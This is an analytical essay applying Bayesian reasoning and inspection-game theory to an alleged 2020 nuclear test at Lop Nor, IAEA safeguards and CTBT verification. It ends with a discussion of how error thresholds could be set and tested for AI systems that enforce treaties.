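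The likelihood ratio for the P/S reading is also a matter of judgement. If 90% of explosions and 9% of small earthquakes would show such strong P waves at Makanchi, the ratio is 10. A ratio of 100 would require an error rate of about 1%. Kim and colleagues claimed roughly that rate for North Korea, but they had 24 known local events for comparison. Past tests at Lop Nor are a poor guide to one of magnitude 2.75. Waldhauser gives the magnitudes of those tests as 4.5 to 6.5, so even the weakest produced waves more than 50 times as large.

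Larger events at Lop Nor are much easier to classify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines an mb 4.8 event close to the test site. Its waves at stations across central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of tests. The waves from the 2020 event were about a hundred times weaker.

Both ratios compare a test with an earthquake. A mine blast is also an explosion, and the P/S reading does little to distinguish it from a nuclear one. If half of the non-nuclear tremors are blasts, and blasts show strong P waves as often as tests do, the reading can rule out at most the other half, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the station is. An analyst can use ratios of 10 or 100 only with other grounds for ruling out a blast.

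| Assumed secret tests | Innocent tremors a year | Prior odds | Ratio of 2 (blasts not ruled out) | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 200 | 1 to 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| One a year | 100 | 1 to 100 | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| Three a year | 30 | 1 to 10 | 17% | 50% | 91% |

The probability that the event was a nuclear test ranges from 0.1% to 91%, depending on assumptions that the public evidence can't settle. The middle of the table seems the most reasonable place to start, and it gives a probability of around 10%. That is about ten times the prior probability in that row, so the seismic evidence supports the accusation, but it is far from enough to establish that China conducted a test.

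### "Very little possibility"

Yeaw said there was very little possibility of "anything but an explosion", and he may be right. If half of the tremors in the region are industrial blasts, the probability of an explosion is 50% before anyone examines the seismic waves. A likelihood ratio of 10 from the P/S measurement raises that probability to 91%, and a likelihood ratio of 100 raises it to 99%.

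Because blasts are common, it is easy to believe that the event was an explosion, but an explosion is poor evidence of a nuclear test. In the middle row of the table, there are 100 innocent tremors a year, 50 of them blasts, and one nuclear test. Even if the waves proved that the event was an explosion, the odds of a test would be 1 to 50.

Yeaw tried to close this gap by saying that the signal came from a single charge, whereas mine blasts use a series. That would rule out most mine blasts, but it is doubtful that one station 720 km away could reliably show this for so weak an event. It would also not rule out a single chemical charge. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in *Science*, thought a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced the signal and saw nothing in it that was unique to a nuclear explosion or even to the test site. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear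 Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, also lists a large conventional explosion at Lop Nor and a subcritical experiment among the events that may have been mistaken for a nuclear test.

The United States also sets off such charges. On 30 September 2026 the agency in charge of its warheads carried out an underground chemical explosion to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegation against China. The experiment may help seismologists learn what a muffled explosion looks like, and so narrow the range of likelihood ratios. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China may also have wanted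 to learn what a decoupled test looks like, though they meant a nuclear test. A five-tonne chemical test would have been legal and far below the 300 tonnes at which the treaty encourages states to give notice.

Yeaw also said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the event had involved a nuclear chain reaction. The graphs could not have shown this, because seismic waves carry no information about what powered an explosion. Any evidence he had of a chain reaction must have come from another source.

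For a 95% probability of a test, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 190 with the highest prior in the table, 1,900 with the middle one and 38,000 with the lowest. A single weak P/S reading is not strong enough evidence to reach any of these ratios. On 23 February Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that the event was "a probable explosion". He had already used those words at the Hudson Institute alongside his stronger claims, so this was not necessarily a retreat.

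### What secret intelligence could change

Several people who found the accusation credible assumed that it rested on more than seismology. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that secret intelligence might support it. When reporters asked Yeaw whether he had any, he declined to say. Intelligence could justify a much higher probability that the accusation was true, and advance knowledge of the date of the alleged test would be the most useful.

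If a source puts the chance that China set off a detectable test in a stated period at one in three, the odds are 1 to 2, or 0.5. The odds that a particular tremor in that period was the test are 0.5 divided by the number of tremors expected from other causes. The last column multiplies these odds by 10 to account for the P/S reading, assuming the analyst has ruled out a mine blast.

| Period that the source names | Innocent tremors expected | Probability that the tremor was the test |
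|---|---|---|
| The year | 30–200 | 2–14% |
| The month | 2.5–17 | 23–67% |
| The day | 0.08–0.55 | 90–98% |
| The hour | 0.003–0.02 | Over 99% |

So even a source who is more likely wrong than right would justify most of Yeaw's confidence, provided the source named the day independently of the tremor. If analysts noticed the tremor first and then searched their files for activity around 22 June, they would probably have found some, because Lop Nor is a busy site. The match would then be much weaker evidence, for the same reason that De Geer's April traces were.

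Evidence collected afterwards could have the same effect. Science mentions intercepted conversations between weapons scientists, images of a containment vessel before its installation, and radioactive traces that an American aircraft might have picked up. If such a trace were 100 times more likely after a test than without one, detecting it would raise the 9% in the middle of the posterior table to 91%. Osugi points out that nobody has announced any radioactive traces. That is only weak evidence against a test, because a well-sealed test might leak nothing and a government might keep a detection secret.

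Intelligence about China's general behaviour is weaker evidence of this test. Ford argues that the officials must have had secret sources because they said China was "preparing" for tests of hundreds of tons. That is a fair inference, but DiNanno did not say when the preparations took place, and Yeaw added nothing when a reporter asked about them. Ford also recalls a classified annex on the subject in the State Department's compliance report of June 2020. He says officials had drafted that report before 22 June, so the annex could support a belief that China tests in secret but could not confirm this test.

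The same limit applies to a Washington Post account of American intelligence. As UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* summarises it, the agencies believe China has conducted a series of very-low-yield tests in recent years. Someone who trusts this account would move down a row or two in the posterior table, to 50% at most with a P/S ratio of 10.

As an indirect reason to trust the agencies, PISM notes that members of Congress with access to the secret assessments have not disputed them. This is weak support, since members may keep quiet for many reasons. In the 1997 Kara Sea case, officials with full access to the intelligence also expressed high confidence, and they were wrong about where the tremor was. However, that accusation took four days, while the government had more than five years to check its work on the 2020 case.

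More time also allows more searching. In *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, Dengler (2026), a seismologist with no inside knowledge of the matter, guesses that machine learning is one reason the event resurfaced after so long. If a program with a false alarm rate of 1% had examined six years of tremors near Lop Nor, between 180 and 1,200 of them, it would have wrongly flagged about 2 to 12. An official who then presented the most explosion-like of these on its own would be overstating the evidence. The government has not said how it picked out 22 June.

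Nor has it explained why it released only the seismic data. In a CNN report carried by KRDO, a former senior official said that information about the 2020 test had been declassified. Protecting sources is a good reason to withhold some evidence. But outsiders can't update on evidence they haven't seen, and a government that wants to make a case will tend to publish what supports it. It is fairest for them to treat the accusation as testimony, with a likelihood ratio that depends on how often such accusations have turned out to be true, and that record was poor for tremors near Novaya Zemlya.

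SWP applies a similar test to China and treats its failure to offer convincing counterarguments as evidence of guilt. This is probably weak evidence, because China would probably have stayed silent and kept its records closed even if it were innocent. It has been secretive about its nuclear programme in general, and it turned down an invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada.

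China has data that could narrow the range of explanations. The seismologist Paul Richards told Science that China's earthquake administration runs a large seismic network, mostly closed to outsiders, and that Chinese seismologists surely have records of the event. Stations closer to Lop Nor could pinpoint the location and show whether one charge or many had gone off. The accusation would fail if the source was an open-pit mine 100 km from the test site. An explosion in one of the tunnels could still have been chemical, and ruling that out would take radioactive traces or an on-site inspection, which no state can request until the treaty is in force.

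## How high the threshold should be: error costs, second checks and cheats who adapt

A government that sees a 10% chance that China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nor still has to decide whether to drop the matter, ask China for an explanation, demand an inspection or impose penalties. The probability alone cannot settle this, because acting against an innocent state and leaving a violator alone do different amounts of harm.

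### The rule for acting

Let p be the posterior probability of a violation, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A government that acts is wrong only if the state is innocent, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. A government that does nothing has an expected loss of p × M. It should act when the second loss is larger, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Each cost is the extra harm an error does compared with the right decision. A violation does harm even when someone catches it, so M includes only the additional harm of leaving it unanswered.

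In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the posterior odds must exceed F ÷ M. Dividing by the prior odds gives the strength of evidence that the government needs:

required likelihood ratio = (F ÷ M) × prior odds against a violation

The table uses a base rate of one in 15,000, roughly the share of declared tests among the events left after the IDC's screening.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
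|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% | 150,000 |
| Equal | 50% | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 9% | 1,500 |
| 100 times | 1% | 150 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 15 |

A government that treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm has to act in borderline cases where about 99 of every 100 accused states are innocent. For the Lop Nor event, a probability of 10% justifies action only if a miss would be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

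The harm a mistake does depends on the action taken. Asking an unnecessary question does little harm, while imposing sanctions on an innocent state does a great deal. The same 10% chance of a violation can therefore be enough to justify asking a question but far too low to justify sanctions.

### Fixing the false alarm rate in advance

Nuclear safeguards use a different method. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert plutonium or uranium from civil plants to weapons. Its inspectors compare the amount of material that should be in a plant, according to the books, with the amount they can measure. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

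material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, this is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency therefore chooses a false alarm rate before the test, typically a small one such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. It often sets the threshold at two or three standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, an honest plant would fall more than two standard deviations from zero, in either direction, 4.6% of the time, and more than three 0.3% of the time.

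Once the false alarm rate is fixed, the detection probability depends on the quality of the measurements. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, give the formula

detection probability = Φ(amount diverted ÷ σ − z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured difference, z is the threshold in standard deviations (2.33 for a 1% false alarm rate, counting only losses), and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below the number in brackets. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough that one cannot rule out a bomb, and it expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its accounts.

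| Plutonium handled between two stocktakings | σ | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 4.7 kg | 95% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 9.3 kg | 37% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 18.6 kg | 9% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 186 kg | 1.3% |

At the largest plant, the test would flag a year in which 8 kg was diverted hardly more often than a year with no diversion. The IAEA cannot rely on accounting alone there, so it adds cameras, seals and extra stocktakings.

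When inspectors check individual containers, they choose a detection probability, and the standard levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. In a store of 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would have to empty four cans to get 8 kg. By the agency's sampling formula, inspectors would have to check 11 cans for a 20% chance of detecting the theft, 32 for a 50% chance and 88 for a 90% chance.

The Neyman-Pearson approach fixes the false alarm rate and then maximizes the detection rate. Pahlajani, Poulakakis and Tanner (2012), in *Networked Decision Making for Poisson Processes*, applied it to a network of sensors for detecting radioactive material in transit. Like the cost-based rule, their best test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold, but they set the threshold to produce the permitted false alarm rate, without using costs or a base rate.

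A fixed false-alarm rate still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At the 200 kg plant, a discrepancy exactly at the threshold is only 3.7 times as likely after a diversion of 8 kg as without one. If inspectors thought that one set of accounts in 1,000 hid such a diversion and still investigated at that threshold, they would be treating a miss as about 270 times as bad as a false alarm (999 ÷ 3.7).

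The method suits safeguards because an alarm leads to an investigation and because the number of tests is small. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an agency that closes 100 sets of accounts a year can expect one false alarm. The same rate would produce 50 false alarms among the roughly 5,000 seismic events that remain after screening each year.

### A cheap second check lowers the first threshold

Most of the harm from a false alarm comes from the penalty or the public accusation. If a second check comes before either, the initial flag does no more harm than the check itself, so the threshold for flagging can be much lower.

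Suppose the check costs k, catches a share D of violations and wrongly condemns a share A of innocent states. It is worth making when the misses it would prevent outweigh its own cost and the false alarms it would let through:

p × D × M > k + (1 − p) × A × F

Suppose a false accusation is a loss of 100 units and running the check is a loss of 1. The check detects 90% of violations and gives a false positive for 0.1% of innocent states. The base rate is again one in 15,000.

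| Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed to penalise at once | Likelihood ratio needed to order the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units (equal to a false accusation) | 15,000 | 185 |
| 10,000 units (100 times a false accusation) | 150 | 1.8 |

In both rows the check lowers the first threshold by a factor of about 80. In the second row, almost any hint of a test justifies a closer look.

A second check works only if it brings new evidence. In the Kara Sea case, the satellite photographs could not serve as one if they had already influenced how analysts read the seismic waves.

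A check is also a waste of time and money if its result would not change the decision. In the second row, a government that already put the probability of a violation above about 9% would want to act even if the check found nothing, because the check misses one violation in ten and a missed violation would do so much harm.

### The test ban's sequence of checks

The CTBT provides for several checks before any penalty. The table follows the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) and the protocol published by the CTBTO. The Executive Council is to have 51 members, so a simple majority is 26.

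| Step | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the other state | A request by any party | 48 hours |
| Explanation through the Executive Council | A request by any party | 96 hours, including forwarding |
| Accused state's reply to an inspection request | Nothing further | 72 hours |
| Approval of the inspection | At least 30 votes | 96 hours after the request |
| Arrival of the inspectors | Approval | 6 days after the request |
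| Progress report | Inspection continues unless 26 members vote to stop it | 25 days after approval |
| Drilling | 26 votes | Decision within 72 hours |
| End of the inspection | 26 votes for an extension | 60 days, plus up to 70 more |

States should first try to resolve a concern by consultation "whenever possible", but they may go straight to an inspection request. The request must include the estimated place and time of the event with margins of error, a map of the proposed area and all the data it is based on. The data can come from the IMS, from a state's own satellites and seismometers, or from both.

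The accused state may receive the request six hours after it arrives and then take 72 hours to answer, which leaves the Council only 18 hours to consider the answer before its deadline. Delay would also weaken the evidence, because less than half of the xenon-133 present on the day of an explosion is left after six days.

The voting rules make an inspection harder to start than to continue. Abstentions count against approval, so 22 members can block a request by not supporting it. After the progress report, opponents need 26 votes to stop the inspection. The difference seems sensible, since by the time of the report much of the cost has been paid and the inspectors have evidence that the Council lacked at the start.

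The inspectors then search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across in any direction. The area must be continuous, so one inspection cannot cover separate places, according to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. No more than 40 people may take part at a time, except during drilling, and none may come from the accusing or the accused state.

A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of 18 km, so an inspection is useful only if seismologists have located the event quite precisely. Near Novaya Zemlya, NORSAR's margin of error of about 10 km would have been good enough. At Lop Nor, a location error of 63 km would mean a circle of about 12,500 square kilometres, and one inspection could search 8% of it. The CTBTO's locations for the two tremors of June 2020 are also too far apart for a single inspection to cover both.

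Suppose that 15,000 events, about three years' worth, pass the automatic screening and that one of them is a test. The pass rates below are invented to give a rough idea of what the sequence could achieve.

| Stage | Tests that pass | Innocent events that pass | Tests left | Innocent events left | Probability that a remaining event is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After screening | – | – | 1 | 14,999 | 0.007% |
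| Close seismic study | 90% | 1% | 0.90 | 150 | 0.6% |
| Consultation | 90% | 2% | 0.81 | 3 | 21% |
| On-site inspection | 80% | 1% | 0.65 | 0.03 | 96% |

A body that penalised states straight after the seismic study would make about 50 false accusations a year. Completing all three stages first would reduce that to about one a century, but would require roughly four inspections every three years. The Council would have to approve those inspections when the chance of finding a test was only about one in five, which is reasonable for an inspection but would not be for a sanction.

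Each stage loses some real tests, so the procedure makes few false accusations but lets 35% of tests escape. The calculation also assumes that the stages fail independently. That assumption is weakest for consultation, because a guilty state supplies the evidence itself.

Even an inspection does not automatically lead to a penalty. The inspectors report facts, the Council considers whether there was a violation, and the conference of member states can suspend a state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures. The Council or the conference can also take the matter to the United Nations.

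### When the state knows the threshold

A government deciding whether to test can consider the risk of being caught, so the base rate of tests can depend partly on the threshold. So far we have treated the base rate as fixed, as it is for earthquakes.

Mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides how to check. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced such games in the early 1960s with Cold War arms control in mind.

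*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) begins with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Suppose the fare is 3 euros, the fine is 60 and each check costs the company 1.20. Passengers gain nothing by dodging the fare if inspectors check at least 5% of them (3 ÷ 60). The company gains nothing from checking if fewer than 2% dodge (1.20 ÷ 60). In equilibrium, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2% of passengers dodge. The rate of fare dodging therefore depends on the cost of a check and the fine, and is not a fixed feature of the passengers.

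Avenhaus's arms control game adds false alarms. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| What happens | Payoff to the inspected state | Payoff to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| The state complies and there is no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| The state complies and there is a false alarm | −2 | −1 |
| The state cheats and the enforcer catches it | −10 | −20 |
| The state cheats and gets away with it | +10 | −120 |

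For the enforcer, a miss is 100 units worse than a detected violation, and a false alarm costs 1 unit, so the cost ratio is 100.

In a simple model, the detector's readings for an innocent state follow a bell curve, and a violation raises the average reading by two standard deviations. The enforcer announces a threshold and acts on every reading above it, and the state then cheats or complies, whichever is better for it. At a threshold of 2.5, the detection probability is 31%. The state therefore cheats, because cheating is worth 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 10, or +3.8, while complying leaves it with −0.01 because of false alarms.

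| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarm rate | Detection probability | State's expected payoff from cheating | State's choice | Enforcer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 16% | +6.8 | Cheats | 104 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | +3.8 | Cheats | 89 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50% | 0 | Cheats | 70 |
| 1.9 | 2.9% | 54% | −0.8 | Complies | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 69% | −3.8 | Complies | 0.07 |
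| 1.0 | 16% | 84% | −6.8 | Complies | 0.16 |

At a threshold of exactly 2.0, cheating is worth nothing to the state, but complying is worth slightly less than nothing because of the false alarms, so the state still cheats. Just below 2.0, it starts to comply, and the enforcer's loss drops from 70 to almost zero. Lowering the threshold further only adds false alarms. Avenhaus also concludes, more generally, that an enforcer who can commit to a false alarm rate should choose the lowest one that deters cheating.

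At that threshold, the state never cheats, so every alarm is false, and alarms occur in about 2% of periods. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would remove about three quarters of these false alarms, but it would also make cheating worthwhile, and 69% of the violations would go undetected. A critic who looked only at the record, which would show alarms but no violations, might reasonably ask for such an increase.

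The cost-based rule can fail in the same way if it is applied with a fixed base rate. With this detector, an enforcer who took the base rate to be one in 15,000 and treated the two errors as equally bad would set the threshold at 5.8 standard deviations and detect fewer than one violation in 10,000. Even if the enforcer treated a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 3.5 and the detection probability 7%. A state that knew this would cheat, making the base rate higher than the one used to set the threshold.

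Deterrence depends on the detection probability of the whole system, so an enforcer can combine a low first threshold with later checks. The staged example catches 65% of tests, above the roughly 50% needed for deterrence here, and produces hardly any false accusations. But if the Executive Council approved only three in four of the justified inspections, the overall figure would fall to 49%, which is too low to deter cheating.

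### If the enforcer cannot commit

Once the state complies, the enforcer has a reason to stop responding to alarms, because they are all false and each response leaves it worse off. If the state expects this, it will cheat. Avenhaus and Zamir show that in any stable outcome of such a game, when the enforcer can't commit to a response in advance, the state cheats occasionally and the enforcer acts on only some alarms.

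In that outcome, the state cheats just often enough to make an alarm barely worth acting on:

odds of cheating = (F ÷ M) × false alarm rate ÷ detection probability

With a cost ratio of 100 and the detector set at 1.5 standard deviations, the state cheats about once in 1,000 opportunities. With the imaginary treaty detector described at the start, which flags 99% of violations and 1% of innocent events, it cheats a tenth as often, about once in 10,000. But only about 1% of alarms are real in both cases, because multiplying the odds of cheating by each detector's likelihood ratio gives the same posterior odds, F ÷ M.

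This is a reason not to judge a monitoring system by the share of its alarms that prove false. We would expect a high share from both a bad detector and a good one that deters cheating.

The enforcer would do better if it could commit to a strategy. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that when an inspector with a limited number of visits can do this, the other side acts legally as long as any visits remain. Governments find such commitments hard because each new alarm is probably false and may concern an ally or an important trading partner. Automatic enforcement would make the commitment easier to believe.

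### Choosing how to cheat

A state that decides to cheat can also choose its method with the detector in mind. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), an inspection game differs from ordinary statistics because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

If muffling a test halves its effect on the readings, from two standard deviations to one, the detection probability at the threshold of 1.9 drops from 54% to 18%. The false alarm rate stays the same because muffling doesn't change innocent events. To deter muffled tests as well, the enforcer would have to accept a false alarm rate of about 17%, nearly six times as high. An enforcer should therefore calculate the detection probability for the best available method of evasion.

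In material accountancy, a plant operator can take a little plutonium in each period, hoping that every discrepancy stays below the threshold. Avenhaus and Zamir find that when the speed of detection does not matter, the inspector's best test is to add up the discrepancies over all periods and set one threshold for the total, so the operator gains nothing by spreading out the theft.

### Disputed costs and political priors

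The formulas need values for F and M, and governments disagree about both. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the American debate over the test ban was partly about how much harm an undetected small test could do. Two people who agreed on every seismic measurement could therefore still disagree about what to do. A supporter of the ban might consider missing a small test twice as harmful as a false accusation and act only if the probability of a test was above 33%, while an opponent might consider it 100 times as harmful and act above 1%.

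The cost of a false alarm also depends on whose losses are counted. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the game theorist Akira Okada notes that false alarms often harm both sides. Suppose a false accusation costs the accuser 1 unit and the accused 9, and a missed violation costs 100. An accuser that counts only its own loss will act when the probability of a violation reaches about 1%, while one that counts both losses will wait until it reaches about 9%.

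The CTBT shifts some of this burden to accusers. If an inspection request is frivolous or abusive, the Executive Council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and can suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the Council. These penalties don't apply to honest mistakes, so a state that makes one risks little beyond embarrassment.

Okada also points out that when the only aim is to catch a violation quickly, the best strategies depend on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Working out whether inspections deter violations requires "political parameters", such as how much a state would gain from a secret test and how much it fears exposure. No one can measure these well, and the state concerned has a strong incentive to misrepresent them.

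Prior probabilities are at least as politically sensitive. If an international body thought that one tremor in 1,000 was a test in one country and one in 100,000 in another, it would need evidence 100 times stronger to act against the second. This is statistically correct, but the body would have to publish a ranking of how far it trusted its members. Different thresholds would also be hard to reconcile with the CTBT, under which all parties have an "equal obligation to accept verification".

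A fixed false alarm rate avoids this problem, which is probably a large part of its appeal to the IAEA. The agency's analysis of how a state could obtain material for a bomb "does not involve judgements about a State's intention". In practice the agency is less neutral, because it can inspect some of a state's plants less intensively if it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear work anywhere in that state. This is effectively a prior, though it is based on evidence that the agency has gathered itself.

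Avenhaus reports that disarmament officials have often objected to the games for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He replies that showing a state has no reason to cheat requires working out what would happen if it did. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open whether governments calculate this way. A state may underestimate its chance of being caught, or its leaders may want a test so badly that the penalty hardly matters to them.

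Uncertainty of this kind favours a somewhat lower threshold for the first alarm. In the numerical game, the enforcer loses an extra 0.04 units by setting the threshold at 1.5 when 1.9 would have been enough, but about 70 by setting it at 2.0. The difference would be smaller if false alarms did more harm, so the case for a lower threshold is much stronger when an alarm leads to a second check than when it leads directly to a penalty.

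## Thresholds for an AI system that enforces a treaty

Governments tend to hesitate over alarms that are probably false, and a state that wants to cheat can count on this. An AI enforcer is an AI system that judges treaty compliance and can trigger penalties with little or no further human decision. It would act without hesitation whenever an alarm crossed its threshold, and no later stage would catch its errors, so the choice of threshold would be critical.

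### From flagging to acting

Most of the relevant proposals concern treaties on AI itself. States that agreed to limit AI development would need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI.

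Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme in which a state trains its models in its own data centre. Hardware there that both sides have inspected produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that tie the state to one record of what the computers did without revealing it. The state later brings the full records to a second, neutral data centre. Computers there use the codes to confirm that nobody has altered the records, run the other side's tests on them, release the results and delete the records. In 2025 the team thought that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable, but that rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that tools of this kind could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

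In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi instead propose that states use AI agents that follow instructions but refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists the paper among work that builds on an earlier proposal for agents that obey human laws. Before acting, such an agent would find the relevant treaty provisions, consider their plausible interpretations and estimate how likely its action is to breach the treaty. It would refuse if that likelihood exceeded an "acceptable legal risk". A false alarm at this threshold would only stop the agent's own government from doing something lawful.

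The harm from a false alarm depends on how much the system does by itself.

| Role of the system | Example | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Automated tests find an inconsistency in a state's training records | Human assessors examine the records |
| Recommends | The system proposes an inspection and a council votes on it | The council spends time on an innocent state and may trust the system too much |
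| Acts | Hardware refuses to run, or the other side's system withholds the key to a finished model | An innocent state loses the use of its chips or its model |

The examples of flagging and acting come from Harack and colleagues. In one example, hardware encrypts a new model so that even its maker can't use it until the other side releases a key. If the two sides never settled a dispute over the test results, the maker would have to train the model again. Other examples are chips that need a remote licence and equipment that disables itself when someone moves it.

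The team also suggests automatically reinspecting any sealed container of AI chips that loses contact for more than a set number of seconds. If 10,000 containers each had one innocent outage of that length every ten years, the rule would trigger 1,000 unnecessary reinspections a year.

Neither proposal sets a false alarm rate. Harack and colleagues expect negotiators to decide how much certainty they need, and Maas and Olasunkanmi would let the treaty or an arbitral body define the acceptable risk. Leaving the rate open is reasonable for early proposals, but nobody can judge whether an automatic penalty is fair without knowing that rate.

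### The rule of three

Suppose an AI enforcer checks 10,000 data centres once a day, and governments will accept the punishment of one innocent state per century. The enforcer makes 3.65 million judgements a year, or 365 million a century, so its false alarm rate can be at most one in 365 million, or about 2.7 in a billion.

Even this rate does not guarantee that most punishments are deserved. If there is one violation a year and the enforcer detects half of them, it will punish 50 guilty states and one innocent state per century, so 98% of its punishments will be deserved. If there is only one violation a century, the share falls to 33%.

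Testers can put an upper limit on a very low error rate by counting trials that produce no error. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3 (more exactly 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). After n trials without an error, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3 ÷ n

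If a system raises no false alarms in n independent checks, its false alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 2.7 in a billion would therefore take about 1.1 billion checks without a false alarm, or 300 years of operation.

| Operation without a false punishment | Judgements | Upper limit on the false alarm rate | Upper limit on innocent states punished |
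|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.65 million | 820 in a billion | 3 a year |
| 10 years | 36.5 million | 82 in a billion | 3 a decade |
| 100 years | 365 million | 8.2 in a billion | 3 a century |
| 300 years | 1.1 billion | 2.7 in a billion | 1 a century |

The time needed to show that an enforcer imposes at most one false punishment a century does not depend on how many judgements it makes. An enforcer that made a thousand judgements a year would still need 300 years without a false punishment.

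An enforcer that only just met the standard would probably fail the test, because it would average three false punishments in 300 years and have only a 5% chance of making none. To have a 90% chance of passing, an enforcer would need a true rate of false punishments about 28 times lower than the standard. One false punishment during the test would extend the test to about 470 years.

The system would also have to stay the same throughout, and AI models change quickly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. Sixteen of the 18 came out after the team finished collecting questions in July 2026, and the paper appeared in November. Its strictest measure is the probability that a model answers four closely related questions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. Claude Fable 5.1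 scored 50% and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74%. The newer version was better here, but a change that large means an old test record is poor evidence about a new model.

Dividing the decision between two stages shortens the test only if testers can invent realistic innocent cases that fool the first stage. If the AI system wrongly flags one innocent case in 100,000, it will flag about 37 a year. If a second check wrongly confirms one in 3,650 of those, the combined rate is one false punishment a century. By the rule of three, testers need 300,000 error-free trials of the first stage, which take a month, and about 11,000 of the second. But they have to try the second check on innocent cases that fooled the first stage, and collecting 11,000 of those at 37 a year would again take 300 years.

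### Simulation and planted tests

Simulation makes it practical to run enough trials in a short time. If 10,000 machines each evaluated one simulated case a second, they would finish 1.1 billion trials in about 30 hours.

However, a simulation contains only the innocent explanations that its designers thought of. Suppose they left out a type of innocent event that accounts for one in 100 million cases, and the enforcer always misjudges it. The simulation would show no errors, but the real enforcer would punish an innocent state about every 27 years. The Kara Sea accusation arose from an earthquake, permitted experiments at the test site, a broken monitoring station and an alert with the wrong coordinates. A designer might well have simulated each of these without combining them.

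The trials also have to be independent. A billion variations on the same 10,000 data centres would mostly repeat the same 10,000 tests.

The answer key also has to be extremely accurate. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model audit the answers their automatic grader had marked wrong. It flagged about 3% of those as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all answers. A rate of 0.3% is low enough for comparing models, but it is about a million times the error rate the enforcer has to meet.

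Testers might try to run fewer trials by measuring how the scores of innocent cases vary and extrapolating to the rare extremes. If the scores follow a bell curve, a false alarm rate of 2.7 in a billion corresponds to a threshold 5.8 standard deviations above the average. If the true spread is 10% wider than the testers estimated, the false alarm rate will be about 20 times higher than intended. Extrapolation is more reliable at lower thresholds, where testers have less need for it. At two standard deviations, the same mistake would raise the rate by only about half.

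Planted tests, in which overseers secretly insert cases with known answers, measure misses much better than false alarms. Seismologists at Los Alamos similarly inserted scaled-down explosion signals into real records. An enforcer that caught only half of all violations would have a 3% chance of catching five planted ones in a row, so five successes are enough to show a detection probability above 50%. Twenty-nine in a row would show that it is above 90%. Deterrence may not require more than that, but a penalty requires a false alarm rate too low for any practical number of planted cases to confirm.

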